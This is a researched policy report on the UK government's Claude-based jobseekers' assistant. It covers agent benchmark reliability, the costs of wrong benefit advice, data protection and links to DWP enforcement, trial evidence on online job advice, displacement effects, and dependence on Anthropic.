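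In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and its chance of completing the same retail task in all of eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%. Models have improved a lot since then. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported success rates of 91.9% on τ²-bench's retail tasks and 99.3% on its telecom tasks.

Those are averages for single attempts. If every retail task had the same 91.9% chance of success and attempts were independent, the agent would succeed eight times in a row only 51% of the time. Its real pass^8 is probably much higher, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same few difficult tasks. Asking again would therefore often not help a jobseeker whose first request failed.

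The scores should also be treated with caution. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of the test, warns that some of the original tasks are unsolvable or have no fixed right answer, and that the benchmark's method of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real people. A real jobseeker may be anxious, forget to mention a part-time job or use the wrong name for a benefit.

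*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists failures that customer-service tests reveal, including giving wrong information, breaking policy and misunderstanding what the customer wants. GDS could test for the same failures by inventing claimants with known correct outcomes and running each case through the assistant eight times. No such results appear to be public.

### What a wrong answer could cost

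Most people who claim Universal Credit while looking for work agree to conditions such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. If the assistant wrongly told a claimant that she could skip a Jobcentre appointment because it clashed with a training interview, the DWP could sanction her by cutting or stopping part of her benefit. A sanction for a first missed appointment typically lasts until seven days after the claimant does what the DWP asked. A single person aged 25 or over gets a standard allowance of about £425 a month, or £14 a day. If it took her ten days to discover the mistake and attend a new appointment, she would lose about £240. She could argue that the bad advice gave her a good reason for missing the appointment, and the DWP might agree, but she could be short of money in the meantime.

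A mistake about eligibility can cost more because it may not be discovered for months. Full-time students generally can't get Universal Credit, though there are exceptions, including many parents. Suppose a 28-year-old without children asks about a full-time college course and the assistant mistakes it for a part-time one. If he enrols and the DWP finds out four months later, it could ask him to repay about £1,700. If the assistant instead tells an eligible person that he can't claim, the mistake is harder to detect. He may never apply, so there would be no DWP decision for him to appeal.

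Wrong advice from people already harms claimants. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old from Bristol whom the DWP told to repay nearly £2,000 after it reviewed her claim. The Independent Case Examiner, which handles complaints the DWP hasn't resolved, found that the department had wrongly advised her about the service charges on her flat. It ordered the DWP to apologise and pay her £250.

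Errors in official guidance can affect many people at once. Civil Service World's *Culture change at DWP too slow, committee chair warns* reports that Sir Peter Schofield, then the most senior official at the Department for Work and Pensions, apologised for a mistake in its guidance on carers whose earnings fluctuate. An assistant that quoted this guidance accurately would have repeated the mistake.

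Officials' mistakes led to overpayments of £1.1 billion and underpayments of £1.2 billion across all benefits and the state pension in 2025 to 2026, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Each is less than half a percent of spending. These figures measure money paid incorrectly rather than how often staff give wrong answers, so they don't show whether staff give better advice than a chatbot would.

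The same report gives a good reason to build the assistant. Claimants missed out on another £3.7 billion because they hadn't given the DWP full or up-to-date information. A reliable assistant could prompt people to report changes that would raise their payments. But about 45% of that money was in two disability benefits, so a service for jobseekers would reach only part of it.

### Who answers for bad advice

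In Britain, a claimant generally can't keep a benefit payment just because an official told her she was entitled to it. Tribunals apply the legislation, and the DWP can recover a Universal Credit overpayment even when its own mistake caused it. The department can waive the debt but rarely has to.

There are exceptions. In 2023, in *R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, the High Court ruled that the DWP had acted unlawfully by refusing to waive a debt of more than £8,000 after assuring the claimant that she was entitled to the money. The court relied partly on the doctrine of legitimate expectation, under which a public body may have to honour a clear and unqualified assurance. An assistant's answer might not qualify if it came with a warning that the assistant can make mistakes, though no British court appears to have decided the point.

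A negligence claim would probably be even harder. The jobseeker would have to show that the government owed her a duty of care over the advice, and courts have been reluctant to find one where the benefit system has its own route of appeal. GOV.UK's general terms also disclaim liability for losses from using the site. In practice, most people would have to complain, as Jane did.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages because its chatbot had misled a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind British courts, and the passenger, unlike a visitor to GOV.UK, was a paying customer with a contract.

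New York City's MyCity chatbot is the best-documented case of a government chatbot giving wrong guidance. In March 2024 The Markup, an American news organisation, reported that it was telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. Officials kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, which mostly moved the risk to the user. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the case shows that a city can keep offering a tool it knows gives unlawful advice.

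The assistant could at least leave better evidence than a phone call does. A jobseeker who kept the conversation could show what she and the assistant had told each other. But if she used her promised control over the assistant's memory to delete the conversation, she might also delete her proof. GDS could avoid this by letting people download a dated copy first.

She would presumably complain to the government, whether its own staff or Anthropic's engineers caused the error. Whether the government could recover its costs from Anthropic would depend on their unpublished agreement.

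### What "full control" would require

Anthropic says users will have "full control over their data", including what the assistant remembers and whether they opt out. This promise goes further than UK data protection law, which Anthropic says the assistant will follow when handling all personal information.

Under that law, an organisation needs a lawful basis for using personal data. Consent is one, but it must be freely given, and regulators are wary of public bodies relying on it because citizens may feel they have little choice. Consent might work here because the assistant is optional, but the government could more easily rely on "public task", which covers work a public body does in the public interest or under its official powers.

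The choice affects users' rights. Users who withdraw consent can usually have their data erased. The right to erasure doesn't apply where a public body still needs the data for its public task, and the right to object is also limited. If the government relies on public task, "full control" will depend on how GDS designs the assistant and what it promises in the privacy notice.

"Opt out" could also mean several things. Opting out might stop the assistant from using old conversations, delete them, or close the account. If GDS kept its own copy of deleted conversations, as it does with GOV.UK Chat, users would arguably not have full control.

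Information about health, ethnicity, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation is "special category" data, and an organisation must meet an extra legal condition to use it, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. Jobseekers will reveal such data without being asked when they describe the job they want, for example by saying that they can't stand for more than an hour or need Friday afternoons free for prayers.

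The ICO expects AI agents to raise difficulties over accountability, transparency, data minimisation and purpose limitation. Data minimisation means collecting no more than the task needs, which is hard to reconcile with an assistant that improves as it remembers more. A careers assistant could, for example, record that someone can't do heavy lifting but not store her diagnosis. Purpose limitation means an organisation generally can't collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one.

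Stored data also has to be secure. In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the government wasn't meeting the information security standards needed to win public trust. In late November, a cyber-attack forced the DWP to take its online services down. The department has found no evidence so far that it lost customer data, although some of the affected systems held personal data, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). There is no sign that the attack affected the assistant. But months of stored conversations about people's health, debts and failed job applications would attract attackers, and deleting them after a short time would leave less to steal.

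### Automated decisions, assessments and transparency records

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's rules on automated decisions from February 2026. Before then, organisations could make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement only in a few exceptional cases. They can now make most such decisions this way if they tell people about them and let them respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that rely on special category data.

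An assistant that only gives advice will mostly fall outside these rules, because career advice isn't a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. Someone who is refused a benefit by software gains the right to a human review, but she probably wouldn't if the software had wrongly discouraged her from applying, even though she would lose the same money. If the assistant later took on tasks such as deciding who qualified for a training place, the safeguards would be much more likely to apply.

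The law also requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe the planned use, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and how the organisation will reduce them. An assistant that combines new technology, sensitive details and possibly vulnerable users almost certainly needs one. The government may well have completed one, but the law doesn't require it to publish the assessment, and none appears to be public.

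The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard also requires central government departments to publish a record of any tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about them. The record covers what the tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and its risks. GDS published its technical record of GOV.UK Chat under this standard. The government has also published a record for the Cabinet Office's *Assist*, which helps government press and communications staff draft text and isn't open to the public.

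As of early December 2026, the jobseekers' assistant doesn't seem to have a record. The pilot's small scale may explain this, since GDS could still be changing the design. But participants were sharing real information, and outsiders could have learned from a short record which data the assistant used and whether any of it went to the DWP.

### Could a conversation reach benefit enforcement?

A claimant may want to ask the assistant whether she has to declare rent from a lodger or a few hours of cash work. If she thinks the question could trigger an investigation, she may not ask it, and may then make a mistake the assistant could have prevented.

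The DWP runs a large programme of Universal Credit checks called Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff ask claimants for evidence and correct their claims. In 2024 to 2025, staff found that 20% of the claims they reviewed were incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). At the time, the department was using one machine learning model against fraud and error and developing or testing four more.

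In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model to help choose which claims to review. The DWP responded to concerns about bias and transparency by saying that staff would make all the decisions.

No published document links this model to the GOV.UK assistant. The DWP would use the model to select claims for review, whereas GDS and Anthropic are developing a careers adviser. Neither January announcement mentions sharing conversations with the DWP. The fear that one system supplies data to the other is therefore speculation, though the lack of a transparency record makes it harder to dismiss.

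A month before the report, a minister told Parliament that the DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The test is compatible with this statement because the DWP says that claim reviews are not fraud investigations. The distinction may not reassure claimants much. Jane's review also left her with a debt, and her doctor had warned the department about how the reviews affected her mental health.

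The reply that staff make the decisions is more reassuring about the outcome of a review than about who has to go through one. If a model selected disabled people or migrants too often, they would face more demands for documents even if staff then judged every claim fairly. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and questioned whether the programme can keep the process fair as it expands to millions of people. The interviews can't show how common bad experiences are, but they are firsthand accounts of the procedure.

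The DWP's older model assesses the risk of fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to tide people over until their first payment. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the model has been in use since 2021 and is still controversial. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into concerns that it might discriminate by nationality and closed the matter without further action in August 2026 (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). That is a point in the DWP's favour, but it doesn't show whether the newer model is fair.

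The DWP also uses software to read what claimants write. Its *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that scans messages in Universal Credit accounts for signs that someone may be at risk of harm, so that staff can reply sooner. Most claimants would probably welcome this. But because the technology to search such text already exists, the main barrier between a claimant's conversation and the enforcement system would be legal and organisational.

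Purpose limitation offers some protection, but data protection law has exemptions that can allow one public body to share information with another to prevent or detect crime. Conversations could also reach the DWP through a routine handover. If the assistant passed a jobseeker to a work coach with a summary of what she had said, the official who checks her benefit conditions would see anything in it about undeclared income.

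GDS could deal with much of this by letting users see and edit the summary before it is sent. It could also publish whether DWP staff can read conversations, what powers they could use to request them, and whether any model that selects claims can use them. Users could ask about declaring income without signing in, since the general rule is the same for everyone.

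## Whether online advice helps people find work

Online job advice has helped some people in randomised trials, mainly those who had been out of work for months or had been looking at too few kinds of job. The largest trials found small effects on employment or none. Most of the relevant evidence comes from simpler tools that suggested occupations or employers but, unlike the GOV.UK assistant, could not hold a conversation.

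### How advice might lead to a job

Advice can lead jobseekers to send more applications, or to consider a wider range of occupations, which matters if their old trade is shrinking. It can also direct them to employers who are likely to want them, so that the same number of applications brings more interviews. Or it can tell them about a free course or help with childcare that makes a job possible. The functions announced for the assistant, mainly career advice and explanations of support, would work mostly by widening people's choices and telling them what help exists.

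More interviews don't guarantee more jobs. People who widen their search may get interviews for work they are less qualified to do, and then lose out to candidates with experience. Researchers therefore need to measure employment as well as interviews. In a randomised trial, they also decide by chance who gets the advice, because people who choose to use it might be more determined to find work than those who don't.

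### The Edinburgh experiment

Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, recruited 300 people, mostly through Edinburgh's Jobcentres, to look for real vacancies in a computer room once a week for 12 weeks. Everyone used an ordinary search page for the first three weeks. The researchers then offered half of them a version that asked what occupation they wanted, then listed occupations that people in that job commonly move to and others that need similar skills. They could search for local vacancies in all of these with one more click, and maps showed where fewer unemployed people were competing for each job.

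The group that received the suggestions got 44% more interviews. Most of the increase came from searching outside the computer room, so participants seem to have used the suggestions elsewhere. The gains went mainly to participants who had been searching narrowly. They got roughly twice as many interviews as similar people in the other group, and the effect was larger for those who had been unemployed for more than 80 days. People who already searched widely narrowed their search and showed no sign of getting more interviews.

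Belot and colleagues suggest that people who have just lost a job still expect to find another like it, and become more open to alternatives after a few months of rejection. If so, a list of alternative occupations could be useless in the second week of unemployment but helpful in the fourth month. An assistant that retains information about its users could time its suggestions accordingly.

The researchers found no sign that the advice led to more jobs, but their experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect. If 10% of the comparison group found work, then with 150 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 150), or about seven percentage points. A rise from 10% to 15% would have been indistinguishable from chance.

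### From interviews to jobs

The same researchers then ran a trial designed to measure employment, which they reported in *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2022). They worked with a company that the government paid to help long-term unemployed people in north-west England. The 800 participants had been out of work for more than five years on average. Over half had a disability, and one in ten had never held a job. When a participant searched by occupation, the company's website suggested up to ten related occupations and offered a list of 18 that needed no qualifications.

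The advice increased the share of jobseekers who found a job lasting at least six months and the share who reached a set level of total earnings, each by three to five percentage points. These are increases of 20% to 40% over the rates without the advice, a large effect for a change to a search page. But the results were significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if the advice had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large in up to one trial in ten.

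About 600 other people were eligible but never used the company's search page. Leaving them out is a fair way to test the advice, since they never saw it or learned which group they were in. When the researchers included them, the effects were slightly smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. An optional government assistant likewise can only help people who open it.

The strongest argument for automated advice is that it is cheap. The new search page in Edinburgh cost £20,000 to design and almost nothing for each extra user. Belot and colleagues compare their results with a Geneva programme in which counsellors helped long-term unemployed people in person. That programme had a similar effect in the first year, but cost 1,000 Swiss francs per person per month for the first six months. A conversation with Claude costs more than a list of occupations, but probably far less than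 a counsellor. Even a small effect, if real, could therefore be worth paying for.

### Larger trials in France and Sweden

The website closest in purpose to the assistant is probably Bob Emploi, a French site that gave jobseekers personalised tips, suggested occupations and places to consider, helped them plan, and sent encouraging messages. *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 212,277 jobseekers, just over half of whom were randomly chosen to be invited to try the site. *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) covers a narrower kind of advice. About 500,000 French jobseekers received emails with details of particular firms that were likely to be hiring, while a comparison group of 300,000 got no email.

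In Sweden, researchers recommended vacancies to users of the country's largest job board based on their previous clicks. Le Barbanchon's *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?* summarises the results. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026) tested two kinds of message on 52,465 people in France. One suggested other occupations. The other encouraged people who underestimated their chances of finding work to search harder and aim for better pay in the occupations they already had in mind.

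| Trial | Effect on the search | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Dhia and colleagues, general advice | A little more networking and following up of applications; no change in hours or in the range of jobs | None over 18 months |
| Behaghel and colleagues, named firms | Share applying to a recommended firm up by about one percentage point | Rate of finding short-term jobs up 1% |
| Le Barbanchon, vacancies | More clicks on recommended jobs, and more applications | 0.6% higher |
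| Crépon and colleagues, other occupations | Among people with accurate or favourable expectations, 11% more applications to advertised jobs | None measurable in that group |
| Crépon and colleagues, encouragement for pessimists | 0.9 more hours of searching a week | Up 2.9 percentage points among those who had searched least |

The 1% and 0.6% figures are relative increases. If 20% of jobseekers would have found work anyway, a 1% increase raises the share to 20.2%. That would put 2,000 more people in work for every million jobseekers, but a small pilot could not detect an effect of that size.

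Bob Emploi's result should worry the assistant's designers, because Ben Dhia and colleagues had enough data to rule out an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points in the share of people who found any work within 18 months. However, only 27% of those invited took part. If the 0.4-point limit applies to everyone invited, the effect on actual users could have been as high as 1.5 points (0.4 / 0.27). That would be a useful gain for a free website, but it is the most optimistic reading of the data.

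The site also had no job listings, whereas the British tools turned each suggestion into a list of vacancies. Belot and colleagues think this may explain why their advice worked better. Neither January announcement mentions vacancies, so the assistant could have the same flaw as Bob Emploi unless GDS connects it to job listings. A language model can at least ask questions and adapt to the answers, which a website from 2017 could do only crudely.

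People invited to use Bob Emploi were somewhat more likely to say they felt supported in their job search, but they were slightly less likely to say they felt motivated and no more likely to be in work. Satisfaction surveys like those for GOV.UK Chat are therefore a poor guide to whether a service gets people into jobs.

In the trial that recommended specific firms, the recommendations were good but people mostly didn't act on them. Behaghel and colleagues estimate that one in every 143 applications prompted by their emails led to a job, and that applying to a recommended firm was 2.7 times as effective as applying to the average firm on the same website. A jobseeker who sent ten applications to recommended firms would have about a 7% chance of getting a job from them. An assistant that could discuss the firm and help with the application might persuade more people to apply than an email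 does.

In the same trial, applications in a person's own occupation were 1.5 times as likely to succeed as those in neighbouring occupations. A new occupation is therefore worth suggesting only if it has enough extra vacancies to offset the lower success rate.

Crépon and colleagues conclude that different jobseekers need different help. Someone who applies for few jobs because she expects to fail may need encouragement more than a list of new careers. The results don't fit this explanation perfectly. Pessimistic jobseekers mostly ignored the suggested occupations, but the suggestions still improved their chances of finding work, apparently because they sent more unsolicited applications. More of the jobs they found were temporary.

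### What trials of AI advisers have measured

Trials of conversational AI have so far reported mostly on how people feel and what they plan. *Putting AI into career coaching* (Ebner, Hofer and colleagues, 2026) tested a coaching chatbot on 82 people, some of whom had to wait for it. Those who used it had fewer negative feelings over three weeks than those still waiting, and people who felt less negative afterwards also tended to have clearer career goals. The sample was small, and three weeks is too short to learn much about employment.

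In another trial, Soh and colleagues asked students, and later a larger online sample, to reflect on their careers either with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o or in an online journal. The people who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans, according to *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026). This might help someone with an unrealistic plan, but it could leave a young person who has finally settled on an apprenticeship undecided for another six months.

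In the United States, MDRC's *How Can AI Help Job Seekers?* (2026) draws on an evaluation of an AI career coach and recommends such tools for early exploration, alongside personal support from staff. SkillUp, an American careers platform, piloted an AI tool and concluded that it had to help people act as well as answer their questions. That is close to the lesson of the French emails, though SkillUp was judging its own product.

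A trial in Kenya should provide much better evidence. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (2026), about 4,000 young jobseekers were to get guidance from an AI tool, a human mentor, both or neither. Half of the tool's users get only a career recommendation from it, while the other half also get help planning and taking the next steps. The guidance was due to end in September 2026, and the researcher will measure employment and earnings six to nine months later, so the main results can't arrive before spring 2027. The final report on an American study of AI job-search support is due in summer 2028, according to AIR's *ACT AI Study 2026* (2026).

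The best recent result for AI in this field comes from a tool that jobseekers didn't see. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) tested software that recommended which Swiss canton, or region, each newly arrived refugee should live in. Officials made the final decision without knowing which recommendations came from the software. Across 2,000 cases, the software raised the share of months in work over three years by 2.2 percentage points, from 22.3%.

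That software predicted outcomes from government records and didn't use a chatbot, so its success is weak evidence of whether Claude gives good career advice. The timing of the effect is more relevant, because the two groups had almost the same employment rate for the first year but were 5.2 percentage points apart after three years. Refugees usually take longer to find work than other jobseekers, but advice that leads someone into training could also take more than a year to result in a job, so a pilot lasting a few months could miss the effect.

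### When one person's gain is another's loss

Most of these trials compare people who got advice with people who didn't. That comparison can mislead when both groups are after the same jobs. Suppose 100 people in a town are competing for 20 vacancies, all of which will be filled with or without advice. If 50 of them use an assistant and get 12 of the jobs, the other 50 get eight, and the assistant would appear in a trial to have raised employment from 16% to 24%. But 20 people would have found work anyway, so the assistant only changed who got the jobs, an effect economists call displacement.

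If the town also had a few vacancies that employers were struggling to fill, the assistant might help fill two of them. Suppose 13 people with the assistant and nine without it now find work. The gap between the groups is still eight percentage points, but this time two more people have jobs. An ordinary trial can't distinguish the two cases.

In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested whether helping some jobseekers makes it harder for others to find work. They offered job placement help to young, educated jobseekers in 235 local labour markets in France, and randomly varied the share who got the offer, from none in some places to everyone in others. They could then check whether people without the offer did worse in places where more of their competitors had it.

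After eight months, jobseekers offered placement assistance were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains faded, and they came partly at the expense of jobseekers who weren't offered it, especially where jobs were scarce. The researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. The assistant gives online advice instead, so its effect may differ in size, but its users would face much the same competition for jobs.

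Some evidence suggests that online advice also displaces other jobseekers. Behaghel and colleagues cite a trial by Altmann and colleagues in which information about vacancies substantially improved employment, but also displaced other jobseekers considerably when most people in a local labour market received it. In Behaghel and colleagues' own trial, applications seemed less likely to succeed at firms that received more of them, though the estimate was imprecise. An assistant would soon stop being helpful if it sent all the school leavers in a city to the same few employers.

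AI could add to the crowding by making applications easier to write. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines a tool on the website Freelancer that drafts cover letters for people bidding for work. The letters became much better tailored to each job, and users appeared to hear back from employers more often. Some of that advantage may disappear once every applicant has a well-tailored letter, because employers learn less from reading one.

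Belot and colleagues argue that helping someone who has been unemployed for years can be worthwhile even if it displaces a recently unemployed person, who will usually find another job sooner. The government might reasonably accept this trade-off. It would then need to judge the assistant partly by who gets the jobs, and test it in some areas before others to see how it affects people who don't use it.

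### The services the assistant would join

Benefit claimants who use the assistant will usually already have a work coach, and may soon have a second digital adviser from the DWP. The UK government's digital roadmap set an October 2026 launch date in England for a combined jobs and careers service, with personalised coaching, job matching and human help when needed. The Scottish and Welsh governments are responsible for their own careers services, so people there would get a different version. The DWP began exploring the idea at a Jobcentre in Wakefield in April 2025 and started testing new tools that September.

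The DWP's plans have a lot in common with the assistant. The UK government's *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026) says people will be able to get support on their phones at any hour and switch channels without starting again. The DWP also wants to use information the government already holds, with people's consent, to take account of things like childcare. A parent returning to work could therefore end up describing her situation to two government services, one from GDS and one from the DWP.

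The DWP's service should do two things that nobody has promised the assistant will do. It is meant to match people to jobs, and the trials suggest that advice works better when it comes with real vacancies. It will also let the DWP see what claimants have done and whether they are keeping the commitments they agreed with their work coach. That information would help the service avoid advice that conflicts with a claimant's obligations, but claimants may prefer to ask the assistant questions they don't want the Jobcentre to see.

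It would be sensible for the assistant to help people explore their options, then refer them to the DWP's service for vacancies and to a work coach for decisions about their claim. The results from Bob Emploi are somewhat encouraging, since people invited to use it were 2.4 percentage points more likely to meet their employment adviser in the following six months. If the assistant has the same effect, it will increase demand for work coaches' time, which might be good for jobseekers but would reduce any savings.

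The Liverpool partnership focuses on the same age group as GDS's first pilot. Engineers from the Incubator for AI will work in the offices of the combined authority and its six councils. They will explore whether combining information from different public services can help advisers notice earlier which young people need support. Because the assistant relies on young people asking for help, Liverpool's tools could reach some who never would.

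The Cabinet Office says that the tools will be publicly owned and that young people will help design them. The partners must assess the privacy risks and agree how to share data before they use anyone's personal information. Public ownership would make it easier for other cities to adopt the tools, but they could still depend on AI companies, because publicly owned software can run on a commercial AI model. Advisers will make the decisions, so they may catch some bad suggestions before a young person hears them.

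Both projects are aimed at 16 to 24-year-olds, so the government has a good opportunity to test whether young people gain more from their own assistant or from an adviser with better information. Nothing in the Liverpool announcement suggests that it plans to make this comparison.

### Anthropic's warning about jobs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He repeated the warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026, the same month as the GOV.UK announcement. Amodei also expects AI to bring rapid economic growth, but he argues that workers will find it harder to adjust to than earlier technologies because it is improving very quickly and across many kinds of mental work at once.

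Anthropic's motives may be good, but it has a conflict of interest. It sells the technology that its chief executive expects to put people out of work, and now stands to win government business by helping them look for new jobs. A 17-year-old who asks whether bookkeeping is a safe career needs an honest view of how AI will affect bookkeepers. Exaggerating what AI can do would advertise Claude to employers, while playing down the danger would protect Anthropic from blame. GDS should therefore control what the assistant tells people about the future of work, and base it on independent evidence.

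Amodei's argument also raises a problem for the British tools, which suggested occupations that need similar skills to the one a person already had in mind. He points out that entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so AI could affect all of them at about the same time. A tool might therefore send a redundant junior analyst towards legal work just before jobs there shrink too.

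Evidence up to 2025 on how language models affect jobs was mixed. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports higher earnings and little or no change in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to language models. It also describes research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found in American payroll records that employment among 22 to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by around 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025, while employment among older workers in those occupations rose. Other researchers found gains for young, educated workers. These findings all predate the much more capable models of 2026, so they can't rule out a larger effect now.

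Britain's labour market had already weakened by the time of the announcement. Unemployment was 3.9% when Belot and colleagues began their trial with the long-term unemployed in 2019, and had risen to about 5% by late 2025. In November 2026, Narayan said that nearly a million young people were out of work, education or training. These figures don't show how much of the problem is due to AI, since ill health, employers' costs and a slow economy also keep people out of work. Displacement could be a bigger problem for the assistant than it was for the 2019 tool, because the French researchers found that displacement was worse where jobs were scarce.

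Anthropic's defenders can reply that if Amodei is right, people will need more help finding work, and refusing to build the assistant wouldn't save any jobs. Similarly, the employment minister, Andrew Western, said in a written parliamentary answer published in September 2026 that work coaches would help workers displaced by AI, and pointed to £187 million of investment in digital and AI learning.

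That reply is weaker if AI reduces the total number of jobs, because even an excellent assistant will then mostly help its users compete for the ones that are left. If jobs instead disappear in some occupations and open up in others, good advice becomes more valuable, because people will need to find out where the new jobs are and how to qualify for them.

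## Dependence on Anthropic and the plan to hand the system over

Anthropic's engineers are supposed to leave GDS able to maintain the assistant without them, and the government is supposed to own the result. If both happen, officials will be free to change the software. But the assistant will still need a language model to run, and Claude belongs to an American company that has to obey American law. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, and Britain could not get an exemption.

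### What the two promises cover

Anthropic plans to have its engineers work alongside GDS staff "throughout the engagement". AI News presented this as an answer to lock-in, which is when changing supplier has become too costly or slow for a buyer.

The handover plan only partly reduces the government's dependence on Anthropic. Civil servants who helped write the software can correct a fault, add a service or update the rules on a benefit without ordering the work from Anthropic. They can't retrain Claude or keep running a version that Anthropic has withdrawn.

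The handover is also only a goal. Anthropic gave no date for it, no number of civil servants to train and no way to tell whether it had worked. GDS could test this by running the assistant for three months without Anthropic's engineers. In that time, its own staff would have to repair a fault, connect a new service and move to a different model. Anthropic has good reasons to help with the first two, since a successful handover would impress other governments, but much less reason to teach GDS how to replace Claude.

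The promise about ownership comes from the government's August 2025 press release, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention it. If the promise still holds and covers the code, the government could share the code with local councils or hire another company to work on it. But owning software that sends requests to Claude wouldn't give the government the right to keep using Claude, or to use it at a particular price.

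### Who controls each part

GOV.UK Chat is the best guide to how control of the assistant might be divided, because the assistant's own design is unpublished. In that tool, according to the UK government's technical record, GDS controls the database, the software and the Amazon account through which it uses Claude. On a similar design, the assistant's parts would look roughly like this:

| Part | Who probably controls it | How hard it would be to replace |
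|---|---|---|
| Language model | Anthropic | Fairly easy for a tool that only answers questions, harder for an agent |
| Cloud hosting | Amazon, through an account GDS manages | Slow and expensive, though other companies sell similar services |
| Instructions and connections to other software | GDS, if the ownership promise covers them | GDS could keep most of them but would need to adjust them for a new model |
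| Stored user data | GDS | Easy to move if GDS keeps it in an ordinary format, impossible to recreate if lost |
| Test sets | GDS, unless Anthropic's engineers wrote them and kept them | Months of work by benefits and careers specialists |
| Staff knowledge | GDS staff and Anthropic's engineers | Slow to rebuild if the people who have it leave |

The arrangement with Amazon is good for users' privacy but does much less to make the assistant independent of the United States, since Amazon is American too. If the assistant moved to a British model on Amazon's servers, one American company could still switch it off.

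The stored data could also tie GDS to Claude. If Claude writes long notes about each jobseeker for its own later use, another model may interpret them differently. A short list of facts, such as "works 12 hours a week" and "wants to train in payroll", would be easier to move, and users could check it.

The test sets may be the most valuable part of the handover for a government that wants to be able to leave Anthropic. A test set is a collection of example conversations with an agreed standard for a good response. GDS could use one to try a competitor's model over a few days and see where it did worse. Without one, it would have to assemble specialists and start again, and would probably put off the decision.

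GDS could easily lose the knowledge its staff gain, because civil servants who spend a year building agents with Anthropic will become attractive to AI companies, including Anthropic, which is expanding in London. To keep that knowledge, GDS would need to train more people than the assistant requires and record why the team made its main design choices.

### How hard it would be to leave Claude

The Government Digital Service (GDS) has already changed supplier once, when it replaced OpenAI's models with Claude in GOV.UK Chat. GDS says it built the system so that it can upgrade to new models as they come out. This is good evidence that GDS knows how to keep a model separate from the software around it.

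But it made that change during a trial, while it was also rewriting the search and the instructions. A national service would have to keep working throughout a move. Upgrading from one version of Claude to the next is usually easier than switching to another company's model, because the new version accepts requests in much the same form. Still, AI companies regularly retire old models, so GDS will have to repeat part of this work every year or two even if it stays with Anthropic.

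An agent is likely to be harder to move to a different model than GOV.UK Chat. GOV.UK Chat mainly needs the model to write text, whereas an agent also has to choose which software to use, supply the right details in the right form, detect when a request has failed, and stop to ask the user when necessary. Developers get this right by trial and error. For example, they reword the description of a course search until the model asks where the person lives before using it. A different model may not need that wording, or the wording may make it ask far too many questions.

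Because errors add up over several steps, a slightly weaker model could also make a noticeably worse agent. If Claude got 98% of steps right and its replacement got 96%, the failure rate on a five-step task would rise from about 10% to 18%. Developers could probably close much of that gap by adjusting the instructions, but they would then have to test every kind of task again.

The cost of moving also affects how much Anthropic could charge. For example, if GDS paid £2 million a year for Claude, and moving to an equally good competitor with the same price would cost £500,000, Anthropic could charge up to 12.5% more for two years before GDS would save money by leaving (£500,000 / £4 million). If moving cost £2 million, Anthropic could charge up to 50% more. Money spent on keeping the assistant portable could therefore pay for itself even if GDS stays with Claude, because Anthropic would know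 that GDS could leave.

### The June 2026 restrictions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyber-attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find and fix security flaws.

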